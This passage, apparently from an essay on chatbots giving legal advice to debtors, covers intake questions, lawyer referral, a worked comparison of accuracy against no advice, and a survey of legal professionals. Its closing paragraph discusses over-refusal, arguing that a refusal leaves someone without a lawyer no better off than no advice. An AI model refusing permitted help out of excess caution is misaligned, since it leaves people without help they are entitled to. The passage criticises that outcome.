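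An organisation can avoid depending entirely on such signals by asking some questions itself. A fixed form that asks every debtor "Have you lived in another state in the last two and a half years?" will catch a recent move even if the model wouldn't have asked. Software can then send everyone who answers yes to a lawyer, or to a part of the system that has passed tests on such cases. This works only for complications that someone has anticipated, so the organisation should also have a lawyer read a sample of the conversations that ended without a referral.

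When the system refers someone to a lawyer, it should identify the uncertain legal point and the amount of money that depends on it, so the person can judge whether the fee is worth paying.

### Compared with no advice

Many people who ask a chatbot for legal advice would otherwise ask nobody, so a fair judgment of the chatbot has to compare it with what its users would have done without it. When 8am asked legal professionals where AI could help narrow the gap in access to justice, 53% pointed to automating routine legal tasks and 52% to making self-help tools more available. These are opinions collected by a company that sells to law firms, and they don't measure whether anyone's case turned out better.

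Suppose 100 debtors each have a valid claim to protect $1,000 of property, but only 40 would make it without advice. All 100 consult a model that gives the right answer 85% of the time, and they follow its advice. Now 85 make the claim. The advice has helped 51 people who would not have claimed without it and harmed six who would have. Few organisations would refuse to help the 51 to avoid harming the six, though they would owe the six some effort to find the cause of the errors.

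If the claim is of an unusual kind and the model is right only 40% of the time, 40 people still claim, the same number as with no advice. But the model has helped 24 people who would have missed the claim and led 24 others not to make a claim they otherwise would have. An average over all users would hide these lost claims, since the gains on common questions would outweigh them.

The calculation also treats every error as costing $1,000. Wrong advice to do something irreversible, such as rejecting a prosecutor's offer or letting a deadline pass, can leave a person far worse off than no advice. An organisation could reasonably let a model explain a notice or identify a likely exemption even if it is far too inaccurate for deciding whether to plead guilty.

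Referral protects people only if a lawyer is available and they can afford one. For someone who can't, a refusal is the same as no advice, a harm that the test plan can't show. The New York bill as worded before May would give organisations a reason to refuse more often. An answer that sets out the rule, identifies the fact or word in doubt and explains how to make the claim anyway would serve someone without a lawyer better. The cargo bicycle's owner could then list it as exempt and keep it if nobody objects.
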